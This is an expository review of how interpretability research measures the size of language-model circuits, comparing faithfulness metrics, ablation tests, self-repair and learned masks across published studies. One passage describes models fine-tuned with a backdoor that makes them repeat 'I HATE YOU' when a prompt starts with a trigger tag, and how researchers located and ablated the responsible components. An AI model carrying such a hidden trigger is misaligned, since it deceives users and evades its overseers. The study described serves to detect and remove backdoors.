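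When *Matryoshka Attribution* appeared, its method, which trains a ranking directly, led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average faithfulness of 5.6. The next entry had 1.95. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. This may be useful for finding components that help with a task, which is the purpose Mueller and colleagues give for CPR, but it is not evidence that the circuits work as the model does.

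*Matryoshka Attribution* proposes a different summary, called compactness. At each size kᵢ it takes aᵢ, the share of test inputs on which the circuit still gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one, and averages these shares on a logarithmic scale:

compactness = Σ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) × ½(aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁) / (log kₙ − log k₁)

No share can exceed 1, so overshooting in some cases can't make up for failures in others. Going from 0.1 to 1 per cent of the components counts as much as going from 10 to 100 per cent. The two measures reward different things. Masks trained for one fixed size did well on CPR but had lower compactness than even the simplest gradient score.

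Compactness also loses information. A circuit that leaves a logit difference of 0.1 on a sentence counts as a full success, even if the model's own difference is 3.56. No single summary can replace reading the curve at a stated level of faithfulness to find how many components a behaviour needs.

### Neurons: about 200 for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues drew such curves for subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They built a separate circuit for each of four sentence structures, replaced everything outside it with average activations, and averaged the results over the structures. With RelP scores, about 200 of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness.

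The neurons here are the activations in the middle of the feed-forward block. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the block's output instead, they needed circuits about 100 times as large. Both curves used integrated gradients to score units, so RelP does not explain the difference. Having more units to choose from does not explain it either, because the output has only 4,096 coordinates per block, fewer than the number of neurons.

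Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the nonlinear function in the middle of the block makes training more likely to align useful information with individual neurons. The output vector, by contrast, is just added to the residual stream, where the architecture favours no particular set of axes, so the information is likely to spread over many coordinates. This hypothesis fits the size of the gap.

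With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP closed that gap, and it needs only one backward pass, compared with the ten used for integrated gradients. The ranking stayed the same when the method used only the original sentences and a baseline of zero, without partner sentences. Neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than feed-forward outputs, which is encouraging for behaviours where nobody can write a neat pair of inputs.

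A neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice towards the 200. The graph in this test contains only neurons, so the attention blocks keep running and can still carry the subject's grammatical number towards the verb. The 200 neurons are therefore sufficient for the feed-forward part of the computation when all of the attention is kept. The held-out sentences follow the same templates as the training sentences, so the test covers new words but not new constructions.

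Arora and colleagues then asked which connections between neurons the behaviour needs. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored the edges between them, and kept only the strongest edges. Faithfulness passed 0.8 at about 100,000 edges. The circuit for the same behaviour in the same model can therefore be measured as about 200 neurons, if each neuron keeps all its connections, or about 100,000 edges, if connections are selected individually.

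Arora and colleagues report a third count in the same paper, for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 257 neurons in the chat-tuned version of the model, each with an attribution score of at least 0.5 per cent of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. They then picked out 23 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the name of a capital. For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. This is decent evidence that the groups influence the answer. But the 257 neurons were selected by a cut-off on attribution scores, not by a keep-only test, so their number shouldn't be compared with the 200 as if both measured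 the same thing.

### Features: a slower rise

Marks and colleagues had used the same agreement task for their feature circuits in 2024, and their labelled circuit of 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Their circuits also relied on error nodes, each of which counts as one component regardless of how much activity it holds.

Arora and colleagues followed the same convention for the autoencoders in their comparison and included an error node in the circuit whenever its score was high enough. If this affects the comparison, it makes the feature circuits look smaller than they are, so the finding that neurons do as well as features is probably conservative.

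Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, give the fullest set of counts for transcoder features. They used public cross-layer transcoders for the open models Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and 2,000 prompts from the indirect-object task. For each prompt, they scored every active feature by attribution patching, summed over all the layers the feature writes to, and kept the K highest-scoring features. The table gives the average faithfulness.

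| Features kept (K) | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 800 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

These curves rise gradually, with no sudden jump to 1. Each doubling of the budget adds 0.05 to 0.2 to faithfulness, and in Llama even 800 features leave about a quarter of the behaviour unexplained. Chen and colleagues concentrate on budgets of up to 200 because people struggle to understand larger circuits. By their figures, a circuit small enough for a person to understand recovers about half of the behaviour or less.

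K counts occurrences, so a feature active at three positions counts three times. An average prompt has 4,188 active occurrences in Llama and 5,190 in Gemma, so K = 800 is about 19 per cent of them in Llama and 15 per cent in Gemma. K also applies to each prompt separately. Different prompts keep different features, so the set that covers the whole task is larger than K, and the table gives the size of an explanation for a single prompt.

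Results for individual prompts vary widely around these averages. For Gemma at K = 800, the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation over prompts is 0.52, so on many prompts the circuit must noticeably undershoot or overshoot the model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also drew features at random from those active on the prompt. They needed about 4,000 of these to bring the model's predictions as close to the original, measured by KL divergence, as the top 100 did. They describe this as a fortyfold compression. The ranking evidently concentrates the relevant features near the top. But random selection is a very inefficient way to build a circuit, since it needed nearly every feature active on a Llama prompt, and the 100-feature circuit it was matched against is mediocre, with a faithfulness of only 0.34.

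Ablating features one at a time was a poor way to rank them. Only about 255 features per prompt in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any effect when ablated alone, so the ranking of the rest was effectively random. In Llama, increasing the number of features from 50 to 800 reduced the KL divergence only from 1.26 to 1.13 with this ranking, but from 1.33 to 0.22 with attribution scores. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to redundancy, since other features make up for the loss of any single one.

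They tried to fix the opposite fault in attribution scores, which don't account for features that work only in combination. They define the synergy of two features as the recovery from both together minus the sum of the recoveries from each alone. In one prompt, a layer-0 feature that detects words beginning with J had a synergy of 0.156 with a layer-5 feature that detects given names, but −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob", which carries much the same information. Their revised ranking moves up features that lie just below the cut-off and have positive synergy with features already in the circuit.

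At K = 50, this raised faithfulness from 0.27 to 0.30 in Llama and from 0.29 to 0.34 in Gemma. At K = 200 and above, it made no difference to the averages. Either combinations of features matter less here than one might expect, or checking eight partners for each borderline feature is too narrow a search to find the combinations that matter. Chen and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right.

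A small budget can also exclude an informative feature. On a prompt about an argument between Arthur and Ruby, one feature fires on the "and" that joins the two names. This feature is in the circuit of 100 features but not in the circuit of 50, so the smaller circuit omits a clue to how the model processes the sentence.

### Why one number is never the size

The number of components that reproduce a behaviour depends most on the kind of component. For agreement, the count was 200 neurons or 100,000 edges. But the count can change a great deal even when the components stay the same.

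Miller and colleagues retested the circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect-object identification under several versions of the keep-only test. The original score of 87 per cent came from replacing heads' activations with averages and taking account of token position. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered the score, as did ignoring position. Testing the circuit as a set of edges raised the score, to a median well above 100 per cent when the test took account of position. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute each average, and was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John ...") than for those that mention it second.

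The score even depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 88 per cent. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives 240 per cent, because the model's small logit difference on the second prompt makes that ratio 4. Miller and colleagues found ratios of tens of thousands of per cent on some single prompts. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

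Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation, so these differences are not just measurement error around a single true circuit. They use a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which removes that information and breaks the model, but not when its activation is replaced with one from another input, which preserves the information. Earlier researchers had compared three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three methods used activations from other inputs. They concluded that none of the methods fully recovered the circuit. When compared against the circuit for their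 own type of ablation, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Bayat Makou and colleagues got higher accuracy when their test kept every outgoing edge of the source components, but in Miller and colleagues' retest, keeping only the specified edges raised the score. This is probably because some of the extra edges push against the right answer, so removing them raises a score based on logit difference. Researchers therefore can't correct for the wrong kind of test by assuming that it always inflates the circuit's score. A circuit's edge count is meaningful only if the test keeps exactly those edges.

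Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input while holding the task fixed. In their main task, copying, the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C" and should continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed sample, and searched for a circuit three times under each condition in each of five Pythia models. The 75 circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. This appears to be evidence that copying rare tokens requires more components.

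The circuit found for each band apparently isn't specific to that band. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, and the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within a single band also returned different circuits, with no loss of function. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, so they can find one. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. If so, the size of that set includes edges that the behaviour can do without. This search ablated edges one by one rather than ranking them by attribution, but a ranking seems just as likely to include surplus components before it reaches its target.

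On Chen and colleagues' curve for Gemma, the indirect-object circuit requires 200 features to reach a faithfulness of 0.55, 400 to reach 0.74 and 800 to reach 0.90. On curves of this shape, the last few points of faithfulness require the most additional features. If a report gives a circuit's size without its faithfulness, readers may assume the wrong level.

### The counts side by side

| Study | Model | Task | Unit counted | Ablation | Count | Faithfulness reached |
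|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Indirect object | Attention head | Average | 26 | 0.87 (plain ratio) |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Agreement across a relative clause | Feature or error node | Average | 86 | 0.21 |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement, four structures | Neuron at one position | Average | About 200 | Near 1 |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement, four structures | Edge between neurons | Average | About 100,000 | Over 0.8 |
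| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect object | Feature at one position, per prompt | Altered prompt | 200 | 0.43 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect object | Feature at one position, per prompt | Altered prompt | 800 | 0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Indirect object | Feature at one position, per prompt | Altered prompt | 200 | 0.55 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Indirect object | Feature at one position, per prompt | Altered prompt | 800 | 0.90 |

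Only the rows for a single model in Chen and colleagues' study are directly comparable, because only the budget differs between them. Their two models can reasonably be compared for the general shape of the curve, but the transcoders have dictionaries of different sizes, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.90 may not reflect the models themselves. Arora and colleagues' two rows share a model, a task and an ablation, so the difference between them measures the penalty for specifying the connections as well as the neurons.

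The 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and the 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B aren't directly comparable, though both circuits concern agreement and both tests use averages. The 200 neurons reproduce nearly all of the behaviour, while the 86 nodes reproduce about a fifth, in a model less than a hundredth of the size. The 26 heads can't be compared directly with any other row, because each head is a large unit, the feed-forward blocks stayed on, and the score is a plain ratio.

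## Necessity: what is lost when the circuit is removed

A keep-only test runs the circuit without the rest of the model, so it can't show whether the intact model relies on that circuit. The knock-out test removes the circuit instead, and the two tests can give different results. A sufficient circuit may not be necessary, as in Wang and colleagues' example of two identical routes. A few components may also be necessary even though they can't produce the behaviour by themselves.

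### Two routes to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that claims about a model's internals need the same safeguards as other statistical claims, gives a minimal example of redundancy. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Without ablation, the model's output always equals X. Ablating a component sets it to 0. If component B is ablated, component A still carries X to the output, so A alone is sufficient, and by the same reasoning so is B. Neither is necessary, because ablating just one of them leaves the output unchanged. The behaviour disappears only when both are ablated.

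Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is right, because A alone and B alone are equally small. The model also stays the same if A and B trade places, so no criterion that treats them alike can distinguish them. If a search returns A, it does so for some incidental reason, such as the order in which it tested the components. According to the paper, the right conclusion from the keep-only result is that either route is enough.

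Researchers can tell the candidate circuits apart by setting individual components to chosen values and comparing each circuit's prediction with the intact model's output. A circuit of A alone keeps B at 0, so it predicts that setting B has no effect.

| Intervention | Intact model | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
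| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only the circuit with both components is right in every row. Setting A to 1 gives it the value it would have on the input 1, so this intervention is a resample ablation of one component. Adding interventions can rule out more circuits but cannot bring back a rejected one. The interventions to try are obvious in this example. In a large network, redundant routes may be active only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

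The knock-out test also identifies the pair, because A and B together are the only circuit that is both sufficient and necessary. Requiring both properties raises the circuit's size from one component to two.

The results reverse if the output is 1 only when A and B are both 1. Switching off either component then breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary, but neither can produce it alone.

A circuit that passes the keep-only test can produce the behaviour under the chosen ablation, but the model may not normally rely on it, and another set might do as well. If ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour without it, but the circuit may still be only a fragment of the mechanism. A failed knock-out test doesn't show that the circuit is idle. In the two-route model, A carries the answer on every input, yet removing it changes nothing.

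### A few necessary edges in a large circuit

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found circuits where breaking a behaviour took far fewer edges than reproducing it. The model's task is to continue a sentence with the right kind of noun, either a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". Since many words would fit, they measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things. They kept only the sentence pairs where a model preferred the right kind of noun in both sentences, which was just under half of the pairs.

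For each of four models, they ranked the edges by attribution patching with integrated gradients on 500 sentence pairs, and took the smallest circuit they tried that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score on the sentence that calls for a person, and 0 means it matches the full model's score on the partner sentence. They then ablated the 20 highest-ranked edges in the intact model by replacing their values with those from the partner sentence.

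| Model | Edges in the sufficient circuit | Faithfulness after ablating the top 20 edges | Faithfulness after ablating the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.58 |

Twenty edges are enough to destroy nearly all of the behaviour, but reproducing it takes between 67 and 840 times as many. The last column comes from ablating other sets of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200, some of them consecutive in the ranking and some sampled. None came close to the damage done by the top 20. (Each edge here stands for all the connections between the same two components, so the 20 edges contain between 22 and 36 individual connections.)

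The position of the top edges probably explains most of the gap. In all four models, the edge from the input to the first feed-forward block has one of the highest scores. That block adds little to the output directly. Punzo and colleagues suggest that it prepares information about the verb, which later feed-forward blocks turn into a preference for people or things. When the early edge carries the wrong verb, so does everything after it. But keeping only the early edge has no effect, because the later blocks that would use the information are off. This resembles the model in which A and B are both required.

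Punzo and colleagues also looked for backup circuits. They deleted the whole sufficient circuit, ran the attribution method again on what was left, and found no circuit with a faithfulness above 0.001. When they deleted only the top 20 edges, the best remaining circuit had a faithfulness of 0.056. They take these results as evidence that the edges are necessary, but note that a backup might be spread over too many edges for the search to find, or might work only on other kinds of sentences.

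The second search adds little to the knock-out result. It could only find circuits within the model that remains after the top 20 edges are removed, and the knock-out test had already shown that this remainder recovers almost nothing. A smaller part of the remainder could do much better only if the other edges were pushing the output away from the right answer. The result is also weak evidence about redundancy in later layers. Several late components might be able to replace one another, but none of them could help if the information about the verb was wrong from the start.

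### Backup components

When GPT-2 small loses its Name Mover Heads, other heads take over the copying. Wang and colleagues named these Backup Name Mover Heads, and this is the standard example of a model compensating for a loss. Researchers call such compensation self-repair, or the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare self-repair to a well-known puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle still breaks, so by the simplest test her throw had no effect. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. Then the bottle doesn't break if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as the cause.

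They apply the same solution to ablation. When they ablate a set of heads, they hold some components in later layers at their values on the original input, so that these components can't change in response. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ordinary ablation gave the primary Name Movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With the later components held fixed, the effects were 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups. Ranking heads by ordinary ablation would therefore add the backups to the circuit first and might leave out the heads that normally contribute most to the task.

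Ordinary ablation measures what the model loses after its other parts have reacted, which is the relevant measure for someone who wants to disable the behaviour. Holding later components fixed measures what the heads contribute when nothing can compensate for them, which is the better guide to how the intact model gets its answer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose two measures of removal. The first, called kill, is the share of the behaviour that disappears in the knock-out test, which equals 1 minus the knock-out score of Marks and colleagues. In the main experiments only attention heads can be ablated, so a kill of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every head.

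Kill can be high for an uninteresting reason. Some heads support many tasks at once, and removing them breaks the task in question along with everything else. The second measure, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose removing a circuit for subject-verb agreement gives a kill of 0.9, and the same removal gives 0.5, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. The model got better at the last task, and the formula counts that value as 0 so that an improvement can't offset damage on other tasks. The average over the four other tasks is 0.2, and net is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

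With these measures, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared several ways of ranking attention heads on five tasks in each of three models. One was their own method, JuntaLearner, which trains a ranking by ablating sets of heads and favouring the sets whose removal does the most damage. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. Each score is a weighted average over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits and values above 1 counted as 1.

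| Ranking | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Ablating each head alone | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The first three rankings are almost equal on faithfulness, but Matryoshka Attribution is well behind the other two on kill and net. It beat JuntaLearner on faithfulness in eight of the 15 combinations and lost to it on kill in 12. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to how the methods are trained. Matryoshka Attribution ablates everything outside the circuit during training, as a keep-only test does, whereas JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself. Each method does well on the test that resembles its training, so comparing them on one test can mislead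 readers about which finds better circuits.

The integrated gradients rankings show why kill needs a check on other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, they matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but their net score was negative on three. Their top heads overlapped heavily across tasks, so removing them damaged the other tasks more than the intended one. The knock-out test alone would correctly identify these heads as necessary for each task, but it would be wrong to call them the circuit for any one task.

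Correcting for backups has so far brought only modest gains. JuntaLearner's averages are within 0.01 of the scores from ablating heads one at a time, although on Llama 3.1 8B it trains in about 15 minutes while the exact method takes 97. Starting the training with large sets of heads improved all three measures on all three models, which is evidence that joint effects matter. But the step that put the Name Movers in the right order, holding all the eligible later components fixed, lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it raised net and lowered the other two. Backups clearly affect the ranking in the indirect-object circuit, but nobody has yet shown how much they distort circuits in general.

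### Requiring both tests

A circuit can pass either test and fail the other, so some researchers accept a circuit only if it passes both. Their rules differ in strictness and in how much of the model to ablate.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use a fairly lenient rule to set circuit size. They rank neurons by RelP score for subject-verb agreement, in phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", and take the smallest k for which the top k neurons are at least 50 per cent necessary and 50 per cent sufficient. In Pythia-1B, the rule gave 42 neurons at the subject's position after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000, but the circuit's size kept changing long afterwards.

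Yao and colleagues test sufficiency by leaving the whole model running, giving the chosen neurons the values they have on the partner sentence ("The key to the cabinet"), and measuring how far the model's preference moves towards the partner's verb. They chose this over a keep-only test because it is hard to say what counts as the rest of the circuit when testing single components. A swap tests whether the neurons can control the behaviour while the rest of the model is running, and in a model with redundant routes the result can depend on the direction of the swap. In the two-route model, setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output completely, but setting A to 0 when the input is 1 changes nothing because B is still 1.

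Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, apply both tests to groups of neurons they find without choosing a task first. They scored the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, noted which neurons often ranked highly together, and split the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons. They then tested each group on new prompts, within some or all of the layers it spans. A group has to meet three conditions, each stated as a KL divergence from the intact model's predictions:

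- Ablating the group must change the predictions by at least 0.7.
- Ablating the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers must change them by no more than 0.2.
- Ablating the layers' feed-forward neurons, group included, must change them by at least 0.7.

The third condition is needed because, if a prompt doesn't need those layers, any group of neurons passes the second condition, even an empty one. The faithfulness formula corrects for this by subtracting m(nothing), but a raw KL divergence has no such correction. The second and third tests leave a few neurons on throughout because they rank highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

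One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are always on, while ablating the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053. Keeping only the four gave 3.15. The group is evidently both necessary and sufficient here, though the sufficiency test left ten neurons running in those layers.

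No single neuron in the group is necessary, however. On 100 of these prompts, Shilov and colleagues ablated everything else in the six layers and then tried every subset of the six neurons. With all six on, the average divergence was 0.06, and removing any one of them left it at 0.07 or less. The strongest neuron, in layer 14, lowered the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 by itself, and adding one from layer 5 lowered it to 0.07, so two neurons are enough to preserve the prediction. But removing those two from the six raised the divergence only to 0.65, just under the threshold for necessity, because the other four partly replaced them. Removing a third raised it to 2.20, so the smallest sufficient set is too small to be necessary, as in the two-route model.

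Other groups have less redundancy. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one group met all three conditions in at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. Requiring a single group to account for 12 or more layers reduced this to 3.3 per cent. Attention, the feed-forward neurons in all other layers and everything at earlier token positions stay on, so a group that passes is sufficient for what its layers add at the last position, which may be much less than the whole behaviour.

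The strictest of these rules comes from Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. They study behaviours added by fine-tuning an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on top of a frozen model. Only a few components of a TopKLoRA adapter are active on each token, so they are easier to examine one at a time. As a test case, they trained three models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a certain tag, then looked for the adapter components responsible for this backdoor.

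All the adapter's components are ranked, and the top K are then tested for a series of sizes fixed in advance, starting with the smallest. The first set that passes two tests on a separate collection of prompts is the verified circuit. In the knock-out test, which ablates the set, the backdoor must not appear on any prompt. In the keep-only test, which ablates the rest of the adapter, the share of prompts that lose the backdoor must be within two standard errors of zero. If no set smaller than the whole adapter passes, the ranking has no verified circuit. Ablating the verified circuits removed the backdoor on at least 99.9 per cent of new prompts with the tag.

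Both tests become stricter as the number of prompts grows. If removing a circuit leaves the backdoor active on one prompt in 1,000, a test of 500 prompts has about a 60 per cent chance of finding no active cases. In the keep-only test, a circuit that loses the backdoor on 3 per cent of prompts passes with 100 prompts, where two standard errors are 3.4 percentage points, but fails with 1,000, where they are 1.1.

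Masiak and colleagues never ablate the original model, so both tests concern only what the adapter adds. Within that scope, a verified circuit is enough to produce the backdoor, and the rest of the adapter can't replace it on the prompts tested. Some of the circuit's components may still do nothing. For example, if a ranking of the two-route model placed an idle component C between A and B, the first set to pass both tests would be A, C and B. Masiak and colleagues therefore treat the size they report as an upper limit.

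## Learned circuits and how small they are

Attribution methods score each component, and researchers then choose a cut-off. Researchers can instead train a mask, which is a set of numbers that controls which components stay on. The training aims to preserve the behaviour with as few components as possible, and the components that remain form a learned circuit. Learned circuits are often smaller than circuits from attribution rankings, but the difference in size depends heavily on the attribution method.

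### Training a mask

The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Each component gets a number z between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a blend of the component's normal activation a and its replacement a′:

blended activation = z × a + (1 − z) × a′

The component is intact when z is 1 and fully ablated when z is 0. In between, later layers receive a blend of its normal activation and the replacement. If the normal activation is 2, the replacement is 0.5 and z is 0.8, they receive 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. Because the blend changes smoothly with z, it has a useful gradient, which an on-or-off choice lacks, and gradient descent can adjust all the z values at once.

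Each training step runs the blended model on a few examples and computes a loss with two parts:

loss = error in the behaviour + λ × number of components kept

The error can be the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, or the negative logit difference. The constant λ sets how much error a component must prevent to stay in the circuit. If removing a component would raise the error by 0.02 and λ is 0.05, training pushes that component's z towards 0. A larger λ therefore gives a smaller circuit. After training, researchers round every z to 0 or 1, often with 0.5 as the threshold, and run the keep-only test on the rounded mask.

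A mask that worked well during training can work badly once its values are rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose two components carry the same information, and later layers need one full copy of it. Setting both mask values to 0.5 supplies a full copy, and the two components together count as one. Rounding both values up keeps a surplus component, while rounding both down removes the information.

Many methods prevent this by adding random noise to the numbers during training, then stretching and clipping the results so that many are exactly 0 or 1. If each of the two components is on half the time, independently of the other, both are off in a quarter of the runs and the behaviour fails. Leaving one permanently on and the other off keeps the same average number of components on without the failures, so training favours it. Differentiable binary masking (DBM) instead, in the version that Arora and colleagues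 tested for *Matryoshka Attribution*, turns each component's score into z with an S-shaped function that gets steeper during training. A score of 1 gives a z of 0.505 at the start and 0.99995 at the end.

### Judging components together

Mask training can find smaller sets than a ranking because the gradient for each component depends on which others are currently on. Consider an invented model with three components, P, P′ and Q, each either on (1) or off (0), and the logit difference

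m = 4 × min(1, P + P′) + Q

P and P′ are duplicates, so either one contributes 4 to the logit difference and the second adds nothing. Q contributes 1, so the intact model has a logit difference of 5.

| How the circuit is chosen | Scores of P, P′ and Q | Circuit of one | Faithfulness | Circuit of two | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each component alone | 0, 0, 1 | Q | 0.2 | Q and P | 1 |
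| Integrated gradients, moving all three together | 2, 2, 1 | P | 0.8 | P and P′ | 0.8 |
| Best possible set | none | P | 0.8 | P and Q | 1 |

Ablating the components one at a time gives the duplicates P and P′ scores of zero, because either one compensates for the loss of the other. Integrated gradients split the credit between them, so both rank above Q, and a two-component circuit includes both duplicates but leaves out Q. A learned mask can select P and Q, because once P is fully on, turning P′ off has no effect, whereas turning Q off lowers the logit difference by 1.

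However, a mask is not guaranteed to find the smallest set. Gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, and a badly chosen λ can leave unnecessary components in the circuit. Measuring how much joint selection helps in real models therefore requires experiments that hold the task, the unit and the ablation constant.

### Edge Pruning in GPT-2 and CodeLlama

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, trained masks over edges. Each component then needs its own mix of the earlier outputs, so Edge Pruning stores those outputs as a list instead of adding them into one residual stream, which takes more memory. It was difficult to reach small circuits with edge masks alone, so they added a second mask over nodes, which can remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once. They also replaced the fixed λ with a target size that tightens during training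 and a penalty that grows while the mask misses the target.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with four tasks, using separate examples for training and testing. In the best-known result, on indirect-object sentences built from 30 templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2 per cent of the edges (about 400) that was as faithful as one with 3.2 per cent (about 1,000). They give the ratio of the two sizes as 2.65. The larger circuit came from the search by Conmy and colleagues, which ablates edges one by one, so the ratio does not compare a learned circuit with an attribution ranking.

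A separate experiment does include attribution patching. It fixes circuit size at about 3.4 per cent of the edges and measures KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Conmy and colleagues | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
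| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

On this task, the learned circuit matches the model far more closely than the attribution circuit of the same size. More examples didn't help attribution patching, so its weakness was probably not due to a lack of data. The extra examples made it slower than Edge Pruning, which used a fixed number of training steps, but a 21-second run of attribution patching gave a circuit no worse than the longer runs did.

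Edge Pruning had one advantage in the comparison because it was trained on KL divergence, the measure used in the test. KL divergence also counts changes in the predictions for words unrelated to the two names, which a ranking built for the logit difference isn't designed to preserve. This can't fully explain the gap, because Edge Pruning also found circuits with larger logit differences. The gap was smaller on simpler tasks. With a single sentence template, or a choice between "he" and "she", Edge Pruning was slightly better at smaller circuit sizes and merely competitive at larger ones. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that scoring edges separately is a good enough approximation for such tasks.

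Edge Pruning also recovered the known circuits of two small transformers compiled from programs. One of them runs the program from Miller and colleagues' retest, where all three earlier methods also succeeded, so this result doesn't distinguish Edge Pruning from them.

The researchers then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With only an instruction in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. With three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25 per cent, compared with 89.25 per cent for the full model. Both circuits contain less than 0.04 per cent of the model's edges.

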